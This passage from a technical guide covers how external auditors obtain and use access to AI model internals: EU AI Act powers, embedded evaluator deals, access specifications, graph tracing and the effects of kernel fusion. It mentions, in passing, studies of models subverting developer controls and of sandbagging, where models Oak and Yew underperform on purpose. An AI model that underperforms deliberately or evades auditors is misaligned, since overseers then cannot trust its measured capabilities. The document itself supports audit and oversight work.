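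No access decision under Article 92 seems to be public as of early December 2026. The AI Office has started with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the requests covered security, monitoring and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation. It may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

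### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific about internals, but it is voluntary. Providers can sign it as a way of complying with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part on models with systemic risk. The drafters assumed that this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that evaluate a model, including the provider's own, should receive adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", chains of thought and other technical details. *Logits* are the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before softmax turns them into probabilities. The teams should also get the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, the system prompt, relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing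 power, and engineering support. Appendix 3.5 extends all this to independent external evaluators and bars the provider from storing or analysing their test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

The words "as appropriate" let a provider say that a particular evaluation doesn't need gradients, and an evaluator who disagrees can point only to the general standard of adequate access. The provider can also do without external evaluators if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing reference model. It can do the same if it fails to find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but it then has to take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

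Providers object to deep access mainly on grounds of security and trade secrecy. The Code addresses the security concern by directing providers to consider the risk that heightened access poses to the model and to take suitable precautions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as compute or training information, is commercially sensitive. Both concerns are real, but neither justifies refusing all access. An evaluator can run experiments on weights that stay on the provider's servers, and the Commission's experts must keep business secrets confidential. Trade secrecy is a better reason to keep an architecture diagram from being published than to keep it from the auditor.

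### Embedded evaluators and other agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a workshop in January 2027, defines an *embedded evaluation* as one in which qualified outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. It lists internal-only models, training data, deployment logs and incident records among the examples of access for experts to consider, but doesn't mention activations.

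Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms are strong for an investigation of how the company manages risk, but METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

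Excluding the architecture would seriously hinder an audit of the computation, because a computation graph describes the architecture. Even raw activations reveal some of it. Anyone who receives the example model's residual stream after every layer can tell that the model has 32 layers and that each vector has 4,096 numbers. On a strict reading, the exclusion would rule out both the graph and the activations. METR may have a more generous arrangement in practice, but an auditor negotiating similar terms should ask for an explicit exception.

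Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic also works with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

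In November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of resources the assessors may receive, depending on the assessment. These include model checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

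- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Apollo can send queries to intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, feasibility or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable.
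- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using samples from checkpoints and records of the training.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, will "analyze model internals". Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some.

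Goodfire, the only assessor explicitly promised access to internals, therefore does the work that least resembles an audit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it doesn't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

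Government bodies also negotiate access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes how ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic proposed access in late May, and the two sides then negotiated its type and scope for months while the White House restricted foreign access to the model. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's institute didn't get 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter. The Commission's spokesperson mentioned only testing the model, which doesn't require access to its internals.

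| Route | Who gets access | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Article 92 and Regulation 2026/1755 | The Commission and its appointed experts | It can order weights, code and "system state"; activations and gradients not named |
| Code of Practice | External evaluators of signatories' models | Activations and gradients, "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR employees | Employee-like access to systems, but not to the architecture |
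| OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR and Transluce | Embedded staff | Checkpoints, records or evaluations, depending on the assessor; no express promise of activations |
| OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire | Embedded interpretability researchers | Yes, mainly for OpenAI's own use |
| Anthropic's agreement with ENISA | Agency staff | Testing of one model version; no public promise of internals |

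A legal duty to undergo audits, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, does not automatically give the auditor a right to inspect the model's internals. The auditor can read activations only if the law or the audit contract provides for it.

### Turning "access to the model" into a specification

Whichever route he uses, an auditor who asks for "access to the model" may get a login to a chat page. Suppose that he wants to know whether the example model recognises tests, and which layers matter for it. He has 2,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, half of them from tests and half from ordinary use, and the provider serves the model with vLLM. A usable request could look like this:

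| Item | What the auditor asks for |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The weights serving customers on 1 December 2026, with a hash of every weight file and the system prompt; also the last checkpoint before safety training |
| Numerical precision | The number formats used in service for weights and activations, here bfloat16 |
| Engine version | The exact release of vLLM in service, any local changes to it, and the type and number of GPUs |
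| Compiler settings | The full production settings, plus a second copy of the model in eager execution |
| Recording points | The residual stream after each of the 32 layers, for every token of all 2,000 prompts; the attention patterns of all heads for 50 prompts |
| Interventions | Permission to replace, add to or zero the residual stream at those points; gradients of a chosen output score at the same points |
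| Throughput | At least 1,000 tokens per second with interventions running, for 20 business days |

If the request doesn't name a *checkpoint*, the provider can choose the version, and the auditor may examine one that customers no longer use. A hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file, lets both sides confirm later which files they meant, because in practice it changes if any weight changes. The request includes an earlier checkpoint because the released one may not show how a problem arose. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

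*Numerical precision* affects the values a model computes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so if a block adds 1 to a residual-stream value of 256, the result rounds back to 256. A 32-bit copy would keep the added 1, and an auditor using that copy could attribute an effect to a block that has none in the deployed model. The auditor's copy could also be less precise than the deployed model. Using 8-bit weights would shrink the model from 16 gigabytes to 8 and might change its behavior.

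If the request omits the engine version, the auditor can't reproduce his measurements after an update, because a new release may divide the work differently or rename the places where his recording code attaches. If it omits the compiler settings, he may get only a compiled copy, which doesn't expose the intermediate values inside fused operations, or only an eager (uncompiled) copy, which customers never use. With both copies, he can run the same prompts through each and check whether the outputs agree.

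If a request asks for "activations" without naming *recording points*, the provider can comply by supplying only those from the final layer, where the blue team's probe failed on Oak. Even "the output of layer 12" is ambiguous, since it could mean what the feed-forward block adds, FeedForward(h′), or the stream after the addition, h″. Naming the points also lets the provider work out how much storage the audit needs. At two bytes per number, the residual stream takes 262,144 bytes per token, or about 524 gigabytes for all 2,000 prompts. The attention patterns would take another 4.1 terabytes, so the request limits them to 50 prompts, or about 102 gigabytes.

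Without permission for *interventions*, the auditor can only use probes, and can't test whether what they detect affects the model's behaviour. Gradients need to be listed separately because inference engines are normally built only to run a model forwards, so the provider may have to set up another copy in different software. It is better to learn this before the 20 days begin.

*Throughput* determines whether the experiment fits into the time allowed. One ordinary run of the prompts uses 2 million tokens. Repeating it with an intervention at each of the 32 layers in turn brings the total to 33 runs and 66 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second this takes just over 18 hours, but at 20 tokens per second it takes 38 days. A limit on latency matters more for an AI agent that picks each question after reading the last answer, because it can't ask them all at once. Ten thousand such questions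 take under 6 hours at 2 seconds each and about 83 hours at 30 seconds each.

The Commission could put all these items into a decision under Article 2, and an auditor working by agreement could attach them to the contract. A provider that keeps its architecture secret may refuse to number its layers. The auditor can then specify points by relative depth, such as a quarter and halfway through the model, and accept probe scores from the provider's server instead of vectors. The auditor should get a written answer to each item, with a reason for every refusal, and the right to publish the answers and reasons. Apollo secured a similar right from OpenAI to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

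## Extracting an explicit graph from the model's code

An auditor usually gets a computation graph by *tracing* the model's code. The auditor can then save the graph, search it and run it without the original program. Tracing works well on a plain transformer like the example model. When it fails, it may stop with an error or produce a graph that looks complete but is missing part of the model.

### How tracing works

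Tracing needs a sample input, mainly for its size. PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) describes two modes. In non-strict mode, Python runs the model's code as usual, but with *fake tensors* in place of the real tensors (PyTorch's name for arrays). Fake tensors have a shape and a number type but no data. In strict mode, TorchDynamo analyses the code without running it. PyTorch recommends non-strict mode for most models. The same page lists strict mode as the default, but the reference text reproduced by Mintlify lists non-strict mode, so an auditor should ask which mode the provider used.

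For the hand-worked network with units A and B, non-strict tracing goes like this:

1. The tracer creates a fake input of two numbers and fake weights of the right shapes.
2. The code multiplies the input by the first weights. The tracer adds a node for this, and a shape rule that comes with the operation works out that the result has two numbers.
3. The code applies ReLU, and the tracer adds a second node, again with two numbers.
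4. The code multiplies by the second weights, and the tracer adds a third node with one number.
5. The tool stores the three nodes with their shapes, number types and source lines, the names of the weights, and any conditions on the size of the input.

None of these steps uses the values of the weights. A provider could therefore share the graph and keep the weights secret, although PyTorch's export file normally contains both.

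The tracer treats arrays as values that may change from run to run, but it records ordinary Python numbers and switches as constants. In one of PyTorch's examples, the code receives an array and the number 3, adds 7 to the 3, and adds the result to the array. The graph contains only an addition of 10. Likewise, if the model's code has a switch for an extra safety step, the graph contains only what the switch selected at export. The tracer also unrolls loops, so the loop over the example model's 32 layers becomes 32 copies of a layer.

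### What the main formats keep

*torch.fx*, PyTorch's older tracer, runs the model's code on symbols called proxies instead of data. It keeps standard layers as single nodes under their own names, so its graphs are the easiest to read. It doesn't record shapes unless a further step adds them, and PyTorch doesn't specify what other information a node must contain.

*torch.export* records smaller operations, from PyTorch's built-in library ATen. PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) describes three levels of detail. The default level uses about 3,000 operators, some of which overwrite their inputs. The second uses about 2,000, none of which overwrite their inputs, which helps an auditor because every intermediate value keeps its own name. The third breaks operations down further and uses only about 180 operators.

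Breaking operations down into simpler ones makes a graph easier for a program to check but harder for a person to read. An example from PyTorch is replacing ReLU with (x > 0) × x. For unit values of (−1, 4), the comparison gives (0, 1) and the multiplication gives (0, 4). This is the same result as ReLU, but a reader has to recognise that the two steps are equivalent to it.

JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, can turn a model's code into a *jaxpr*, a list of equations whose variables are single letters. The hand-worked network becomes a multiplication, a maximum with zero and another multiplication, and its weights may be called `b` and `c`. An auditor needs a separate list from the provider to know which weights these are. A jaxpr can also contain other jaxprs. If the programmer wrote the stack of layers with JAX's own loop operation, the layer appears once inside the loop instead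 of 32 times.

*StableHLO* is a shared language between such libraries and the compilers that prepare models for particular chips. JAX translates a jaxpr into it before compiling. *ONNX* is a file format for moving trained models between programs. It keeps some large operations, such as softmax, whole. It also stores the weights, but models above 2 gigabytes need separate weight files. The example model takes 16 gigabytes, so an auditor who received only the main ONNX file would have the graph without most of the weights. PyTorch's newer ONNX exporter starts from a torch.export graph, according to PyTorch's release notes, so any branch that torch.export dropped is also missing from the ONNX file.

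| Format | Records | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| torch.fx | Operations and named layers | Shapes, unless added later; branches that depend on the input |
| torch.export | Basic operations, shapes, number types, named weights, source lines, limits on input size | The nesting of modules; branches not taken at export |
| jaxpr | Basic operations, shapes, number types, nested loops and branches | Most names |
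| StableHLO | Operations in a form shared across libraries, shapes, number types, loops and branches | Layer structure; source lines, unless the exporter keeps them |
| ONNX | Operations, weights, version of the operator set, loops and branches | The Python source; the inside of any custom operation |

An auditor may also receive a model in TorchScript, an older PyTorch format. PyTorch has deprecated the tools for it and recommends torch.compile or torch.export instead. torch.export is the best choice for auditing a PyTorch model, along with a torch.fx graph or a printed list of modules for the auditor to read.

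### One attention block at two levels

The attention block in the example model's layer 12 shows how much readability the smaller operations cost. (The code counts layers from zero, so this is the thirteenth layer, and an auditor who asks for "the twelfth layer" may get a different one.) For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the list of named modules is short. The names here are those in Hugging Face's version of the code, and each begins with `model.layers.12`:

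| Module | Shape of the result |
|---|---|
| `input_layernorm` | 1,000 × 4,096 |
| `self_attn.q_proj` (queries) | 1,000 × 4,096 |
| `self_attn.k_proj` (keys) | 1,000 × 1,024 |
| `self_attn.v_proj` (values) | 1,000 × 1,024 |
| `self_attn.o_proj` (output matrix) | 1,000 × 4,096 |

Anyone who knows transformers can read this list, but it has no entry for the attention pattern because the scores and the softmax are computed by lines of code inside `self_attn`. Neither these steps nor the addition to the residual stream has its own module.

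After decomposition, the same block looks roughly like this, with steps that only reshape or convert arrays mostly left out:

| Operation | Shape of the result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `pow`, `mean`, `add`, `rsqrt`, `mul`, `mul` | 1,000 × 4,096 | Normalisation |
| `mm` | 1,000 × 4,096 | Queries |
| `mm` | 1,000 × 1,024 | Keys |
| `mm` | 1,000 × 1,024 | Values |
| `view`, `permute` | 32 × 1,000 × 128 for queries; 8 × 1,000 × 128 for keys and values | Splitting into heads |
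| `mul`, `neg`, `cat`, `mul`, `add` | Unchanged | Rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position |
| `expand` | 32 × 1,000 × 128 | Giving each set of keys and values to four heads |
| `bmm` | 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 | Scores |
| `mul` | 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 | Multiplying by 0.0884 |
| `add` | 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 | Mask |
| `_softmax` | 32 × 1,000 × 1,000 | Attention pattern |
| `bmm` | 32 × 1,000 × 128 | Weighted average of the values |
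| `permute`, `view` | 1,000 × 4,096 | Joining the heads |
| `mm` | 1,000 × 4,096 | Output matrix |
| `add` | 1,000 × 4,096 | Adding to the residual stream |

The attention pattern now has a node, so an auditor can request its values. The full graph of the attention block has about 75 nodes, and only about a third of them do arithmetic. The feed-forward block adds about 25 per layer, so the 32 layers have over 3,000 nodes in total. The tracer stored the scaling factor from the attention formula, 1/√128, only as its result, 0.0884.

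The graph doesn't include the purposes in the last column. PyTorch names nodes after their operations and numbers them. The query multiplication in layer 12 is called `mm_84` because the twelve layers before it contain 84 matrix multiplications. An auditor can still identify it through its weights, because the export lists each weight's original name, here `model.layers.12.self_attn.q_proj.weight`. The softmax has no weights, so an auditor can't identify it this way, and its pointer to the source code doesn't help much because all 32 layers run the same lines.

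Another piece of metadata, the path of modules that led to each operation, does distinguish the layers. PyTorch's *[export] Improve consistency for nn_module_stack metadata, add checks to _trace.py* adds checks that this path is present on ordinary nodes and notes that the path could be empty inside branches. PyVideo's *What’s New in Export?*, a conference talk summary, mentions a tool that rebuilds the original module structure from the flattened graph. An auditor should ask for the graph with this metadata intact, since a provider can strip it without affecting the results.

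The result also depends on how the programmer wrote the attention step. If the code calls PyTorch's ready-made attention function, the default export shows everything from the scores to the weighted average as one node, so the graph again omits the attention pattern. The provider can usually avoid this by choosing the version of the code that performs the steps separately.

### How tracing fails

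**Branches that depend on data** are a problem because a fake tensor has no data. If the code applies one function when the sum of an array is positive and another when it isn't, the tracer can't determine which function to apply. torch.export stops with an error, and the programmer has to rewrite the choice with `torch.cond`, which puts both branches in the graph. torch.fx also reports an error when a branch depends on its symbols.

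A wrong graph is worse for an auditor than a tracing error. A post on PyTorch's forum, *Use of random and fx symbolic tracing*, describes code that applies ReLU only if a random number is below 0.5. torch.fx traces it without raising an error. The random number isn't one of the tracer's symbols, so Python draws it once during tracing, and the resulting graph either always applies ReLU or never does, depending on that draw.

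PyTorch's *Non-strict Tracing Programming Model* (2025) warns of similar silent errors when code relies on anything besides its explicit inputs. In one example, a function adds a global variable to its input. The variable is 1 during tracing, and when the program later changes it to 2, the function adds 2 but the graph still adds 1. An auditor can look for such cases by searching the source code for global variables and random numbers, and comparing the outputs of the code and the graph on the same inputs after the program has run for a while.

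**Graph breaks** occur when torch.compile, the PyTorch compiler, reaches code it can't trace. It ends the current graph, lets Python run that code, and then starts a new graph. The model still works, but an auditor who collects the compiler's graphs gets fragments with unrecorded Python between them. torch.export reports an error instead, because it has to produce a single graph. PyTorch's draft-export mode lists the breaks in advance.

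**Fixed input sizes** are the default in torch.export. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a small network traced on 32 rows of data fails when run on 64, with the message "Guard failed: x1.size()[0] == 32". A graph of the example model traced on 1,000 tokens would likewise fail on a prompt of 1,001. If the provider declares the length flexible, the graph shows a symbol such as `s24` instead of the number, along with its allowed range. However, the tracer assumes that a flexible size is neither 0 nor 1. The graph may still work at those sizes, but an auditor should test it on a single token.

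Once a model has started to answer, serving software usually runs it on only the newest token, with the stored keys and values of earlier tokens as extra inputs. A graph traced on a prompt alone lacks these inputs, so it doesn't describe this step. The provider may have to export two graphs, one for reading the prompt and one for generating each token.

**Custom operations** each appear as a single node, however complex their code is. To add one, a programmer supplies the code and a rule for the output's shape, and the tracer uses only the rule. In PyTorch's example, the rule for a custom sine function returns an empty array of the same shape as the input. The programmer also picks the name, so a node called `sin` could compute a cosine and the graph would look the same. When the tracer fails on a custom kernel, PyTorch shows an error message with the advice to wrap the kernel in an "opaque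 custom op". The export then succeeds, but an auditor needs the operation's source code to know what the node does.

**Expert routing** combines several of these problems. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The example model has no experts, but a variant might have 8 per layer and use 2 for each token. The router's choice depends on the data, and so does the number of tokens each expert receives. A provider has three ways round this:

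- It can rewrite the code so that every expert processes every token and the router's weights set the unwanted results to zero. The graph is then complete, but it does four times as much expert arithmetic as the served model.
- It can wrap the whole step in a custom operation, and the graph then has one opaque node per layer.
- It can trace real data, in which case an expert that no sample token used may be missing or connected to nothing.

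The variant would have 768 expert matrices (32 layers × 8 experts × 3 matrices), so an auditor can check for missing experts by counting the matrices. Even a complete graph shows only which experts exist. To learn which ones processed a particular token, the auditor has to record the router's output during a run.

### Graphs for a single input

Some tools handle branches that depend on data by recording a real run. TorchLens, a Python package by JohnMark Taylor and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, runs a PyTorch model on an actual input and logs each operation with its result. The graph covers only the path that this input took, so an auditor should compare graphs from many inputs. TorchLens also requires eager execution, and it cannot record intermediate results within an operation that computes attention in one step.

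An *inference provenance graph* goes down to individual units and keeps only the active ones. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025), in *DeepProv*, took the idea from security software that logs which programs touched which files. Their nodes are neurons, or channels in networks that process images, and their edges carry the weights between them. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, keep a node v if its activation is large enough:

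‖h_v‖ ≥ τ

where h_v is the node's activation and τ is a threshold. An edge joins two nodes if one contributes to the other. It carries the learned weight if there is one, and the value 1 for operations without weights.

For the inputs (1, 3), the hand-worked network's provenance graph contains unit B, its two incoming weights of 1 and its outgoing weight of 0.5. It omits unit A, whose activation is zero. Changing A's outgoing weight from 3 to 300 doesn't change this graph, so a provenance graph can't reveal a hidden behaviour unless the auditor uses an input that activates it.

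Both projects tested the graphs on *adversarial examples*, inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. DeepProv compares graphs from normal and altered inputs, finds the units that differ, and moves their activations towards normal values. On a classifier of handwritten digits, this raised accuracy under one simple attack from 5.89% to 73.1%, while accuracy on normal digits fell only from 97.70% to 97.11%. Repairing a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. A larger image classifier, ResNet18, benefited less, and Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues had to add a detector to limit the repairs to suspicious inputs.

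NeuroTrace trains a second network to classify the graphs as normal or adversarial. On a small image classifier, this detector was right 96.75% to 99% of the time when trained and tested on the same attack. A detector trained on attacks that use gradients was also right 98.33% of the time on attacks that don't. This result is less precise than it looks because the percentages fit a test set of only 60 graphs, in which 98.33% means one error. Ben Hmida and Khan didn't test attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it.

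It is unclear how long NeuroTrace takes to extract a graph. The paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds per image for the small classifier in one place and 16 to 21 seconds in another. In the second set of measurements, a graph with about 109,000 edges takes up 5.3 megabytes. At the same number of bytes per edge, a graph covering the example model's 7 billion layer weights would take up about 340 gigabytes for a single token if every unit were active. Neither project has tried a language model, where most of the edges between tokens would come from attention patterns instead of fixed weights. For now, provenance graphs are a research method for small classifiers, and an auditor of a language model will learn more from an ordinary graph with activations recorded at chosen points.

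### What a complete graph leaves out

A graph lists the weights as inputs but doesn't show what they do. The network with a weight of 3 and the one with a weight of 300 have the same graph. In the sandbagging game, a graph of Yew would have shown its extra layers, but the auditor would have needed the weights to find out that those layers did nothing.

The example model's graph ends with 128,256 logits. Separate software then picks the next token, usually at random with probabilities given by the logits' softmax. Many systems first divide the logits by a setting called *temperature*. If there are two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the second has a 12% chance of being picked at temperature 1 and a 2% chance at temperature 0.5. An auditor who tests at 0.5 could easily miss an answer that customers see fairly often at 1.

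The graph begins with token numbers, so it also excludes the *prompt template*, which combines the user's message with the system prompt and markers for who is speaking. Small differences in this text can change a model's behavior without changing its graph. For example, whether Oak underperformed depended on an indent in its prompt. The graph also excludes filters, search tools, other models and the program that decides whether to call the model again. For an AI agent that runs commands on a computer, this surrounding software determines much of what the system can do.

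### Checking an exported graph

An auditor can check the extracted graph against counts calculated from the architecture. The example model has 32 layers, with nine weight arrays in each layer and three outside the layers, for a total of 291. It multiplies by a weight matrix seven times per layer and once more at the output, for a total of 225.

| Check | What to expect for the example model |
|---|---|
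| Do the weights add up? | 291 arrays with 8,030,261,248 numbers in total |
| Does an operation use every weight? | No weight is missing or connected to nothing |
| Are all the expected operations there? | 225 multiplications by weight matrices and 32 softmaxes |
| Is it a single graph? | No Python runs between fragments; any second graph for generation has its own checks |
| Are there opaque nodes? | None, or source code for each; attention as one node counts as a gap |
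| Which input sizes does it accept? | From one token up to the longest prompt that customers can send |
| Which settings and branches did the export fix? | A list of every setting, and both sides of every branch that depends on data |
| Can the auditor trace each node to its origin? | Every node leads to a layer and a line of source code |
| Does the graph run alone? | It matches the original code on inputs that the provider didn't use for tracing |
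| How did the provider make it? | The PyTorch version, tracing mode and level of detail |
| What surrounds it? | Separate records of the prompt template, sampling settings, filters and tools |

The auditor also has to compare the graph with the model customers use, because a graph from a different version can pass all of these checks. If a check fails, the auditor should ask the provider to fix the export or supply the missing source code, and should list any remaining gaps in the audit report.

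## Finding what compilation and fusion have removed

An exported graph can pass every check and still list values that the running model never writes to memory or never computes. The serving software's changes to the graph should leave the outputs the same apart from rounding, so an auditor can't find them by comparing outputs. The auditor needs to know which transformations the software applies and how each one affects the values being inspected.

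### Merging, fusing and rounding within a layer

PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* lists the kernels that vLLM runs for one layer of a Qwen3 model with 8-bit arithmetic, before the compiler fuses anything. Qwen3 normalises its queries and keys, which the example model doesn't do. Without those two steps, an 8-bit version of the example model would need 14 kernels per layer:

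1. Normalise the residual stream
2. Round the result to 8 bits
3. Multiply by the merged query, key and value matrix
4. Split the result into queries, keys and values
5. Rotate the queries and keys according to position
6. Compute attention
7. Round to 8 bits
8. Multiply by the output matrix
9. Normalise the residual stream again
10. Round to 8 bits
11. Multiply by the merged gate and up matrix
12. Apply the smooth relative of ReLU to the gate half and multiply by the up half
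13. Round to 8 bits
14. Multiply by the down matrix

The exported graph has about 100 nodes for the same layer. The two additions to the residual stream have no kernels of their own here, because vLLM can do them inside the normalisation kernels.

Merging the matrices in steps 3 and 11 moves intermediate results without destroying them. The query, key and value matrices become one matrix with 6,144 columns. The first 4,096 columns of the result are the queries, the next 1,024 are the keys and the last 1,024 are the values. Merging also reduces the counts that the auditor checked in the exported graph, from 225 multiplications by weight matrices to 129 and from 291 weight arrays to 195. The total number of weights stays the same.

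Operator fusion does remove values. Step 12 does two operations in one kernel, so the output of the ReLU-like function never reaches main memory. vLLM's *Fusion torch.compile passes* lists more fusions the engine can apply, including one that joins normalisation to the rounding after it. In vLLM's code for that fusion, the combined kernel returns the rounded vector, its scale and the updated residual stream, but not the normalised vector.

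A provider may refuse to switch off a fusion because doing so would slow the model, but an audit can usually tolerate the slowdown. vLLM's table lists speed gains of 2–4% for joining the rotation of queries and keys to the step that stores the keys, 3–7% for joining attention to the rounding of its output, and 5–20% for a fusion that matters only with several GPUs. The table also marks several fusions as suited to low token counts. The auditor should ask whether the engine applies them to every batch, because a value might be available while the engine processes a long prompt and missing while it generates the answer.

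Rounding to fewer bits, or *quantisation*, changes values. The kernel divides each token's vector by a scale to fit the smaller format's range, then rounds it. In the common FP8 format, numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, so a scaled value of 1.30 becomes 1.25. Multiplying by the scale restores the original size but does not recover the lost 0.05.

Folding is less visible. Normalisation in the example model ends by multiplying each of the 4,096 numbers by its own trained weight, and a matrix multiplication follows. Conversion software can multiply these weights into the matrix in advance and remove the separate multiplication. Suppose the normalised numbers are 1 and −1, their weights are 2 and 0.5, and one column of the matrix contains 3 and 4. The original model turns the numbers into 2 and −0.5 and computes 3 × 2 + 4 × (−0.5) = 4. After folding, the column contains 6 and 2, and the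 model computes 6 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 4.

The pair (2, −0.5) no longer occurs anywhere in the folded model, and a probe trained on such pairs would receive (1, −1) instead. The change can show up in the weights. If the provider has folded and dropped all 65 normalisation arrays, the total parameter count falls by 266,240 to 8,029,995,008. Some converters keep the arrays and fill them with ones, so the auditor should check their contents too.

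Compilers also delete operations whose results affect no output. If the source code measures how spread out each attention pattern is, and the served model doesn't return that measurement, the compiler removes the calculation. Serving software similarly skips logits it doesn't need. To continue a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it needs logits only at the last position, so it typically computes 128,256 of them instead of the 128 million in the exported graph. An auditor who wants the probability of each token in the prompt has to request the logits at the other positions.

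### Why the attention pattern never exists

Fused attention hides more than any of these steps does. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) describes the standard method, in which one kernel multiplies queries by keys and writes the scores to the GPU's main memory. A second kernel reads the scores, applies softmax and writes the attention pattern, and a third reads the pattern and multiplies it by the values. An auditor could copy the pattern between the second and third kernels.

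The scores and the pattern both grow with the square of the prompt's length. For a prompt of 16,384 tokens at two bytes a value, the example model's attention patterns would take up:

| Patterns stored | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 16,384 × 16,384 × 2 bytes | 512 MiB |
| One layer | 32 × 512 MiB | 16 GiB |
| Whole model | 32 × 16 GiB | 512 GiB |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the size of the attention patterns at 8,192 tokens as 134 MB per head and 4.3 GB per layer, a quarter of their size at 16,384 tokens. An engine could reuse the same space for each layer, so at 16,384 tokens it would need 16 GiB at a time for the patterns (a GiB is about 1.07 GB). An auditor who wanted to keep the patterns from every layer would need the full 512 GiB, more than six times the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU.

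Moving this much data also takes time. The standard method writes and reads the scores, then writes and reads the pattern, moving 64 GiB per layer in total. Dao reports that the main memory of an A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, transfers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Even at the higher speed, the transfers take about 34 milliseconds per layer, or 1.1 seconds for the model. The A100's on-chip memory is roughly ten times faster, but each of the GPU's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it.

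*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a kernel that does the whole attention calculation in small blocks inside on-chip memory. Dao reports that it runs two to four times as fast as optimised standard attention, with no approximation. The widely used inference engines vLLM and SGLang both use such kernels by default, according to *Origami* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which describes a system for reading model internals during serving.

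Softmax makes working in blocks difficult, because every weight depends on the sum over the whole row of scores. The kernel solves this with *online softmax*, which corrects its earlier results as new scores arrive. For each row, it keeps a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and a running output O. When it loads a block of scores s with their values v, it computes:

m_new = max(m_old, the largest s in the block)

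ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + the sum of e^(s − m_new)

O_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × O_old + the sum of e^(s − m_new) × v

After the last block, it divides O by ℓ. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the number format. The factor e^(m_old − m_new) rescales the earlier results to the new maximum.

For example, a token might have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 3 against three tokens, whose values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 40. The first block contains the scores 2 and 0, and the second contains 3.

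| Step | Maximum | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 2 | 1 + 0.135 = 1.135 | 1 × 10 + 0.135 × 20 = 12.7 |
| Rescale by e^(2 − 3) = 0.368 | 3 | 0.418 | 4.7 |
| Second block | 3 | 0.418 + 1 = 1.418 | 4.7 + 1 × 40 = 44.7 |
| Divide | | | 44.7 ÷ 1.418 = 31.5 |

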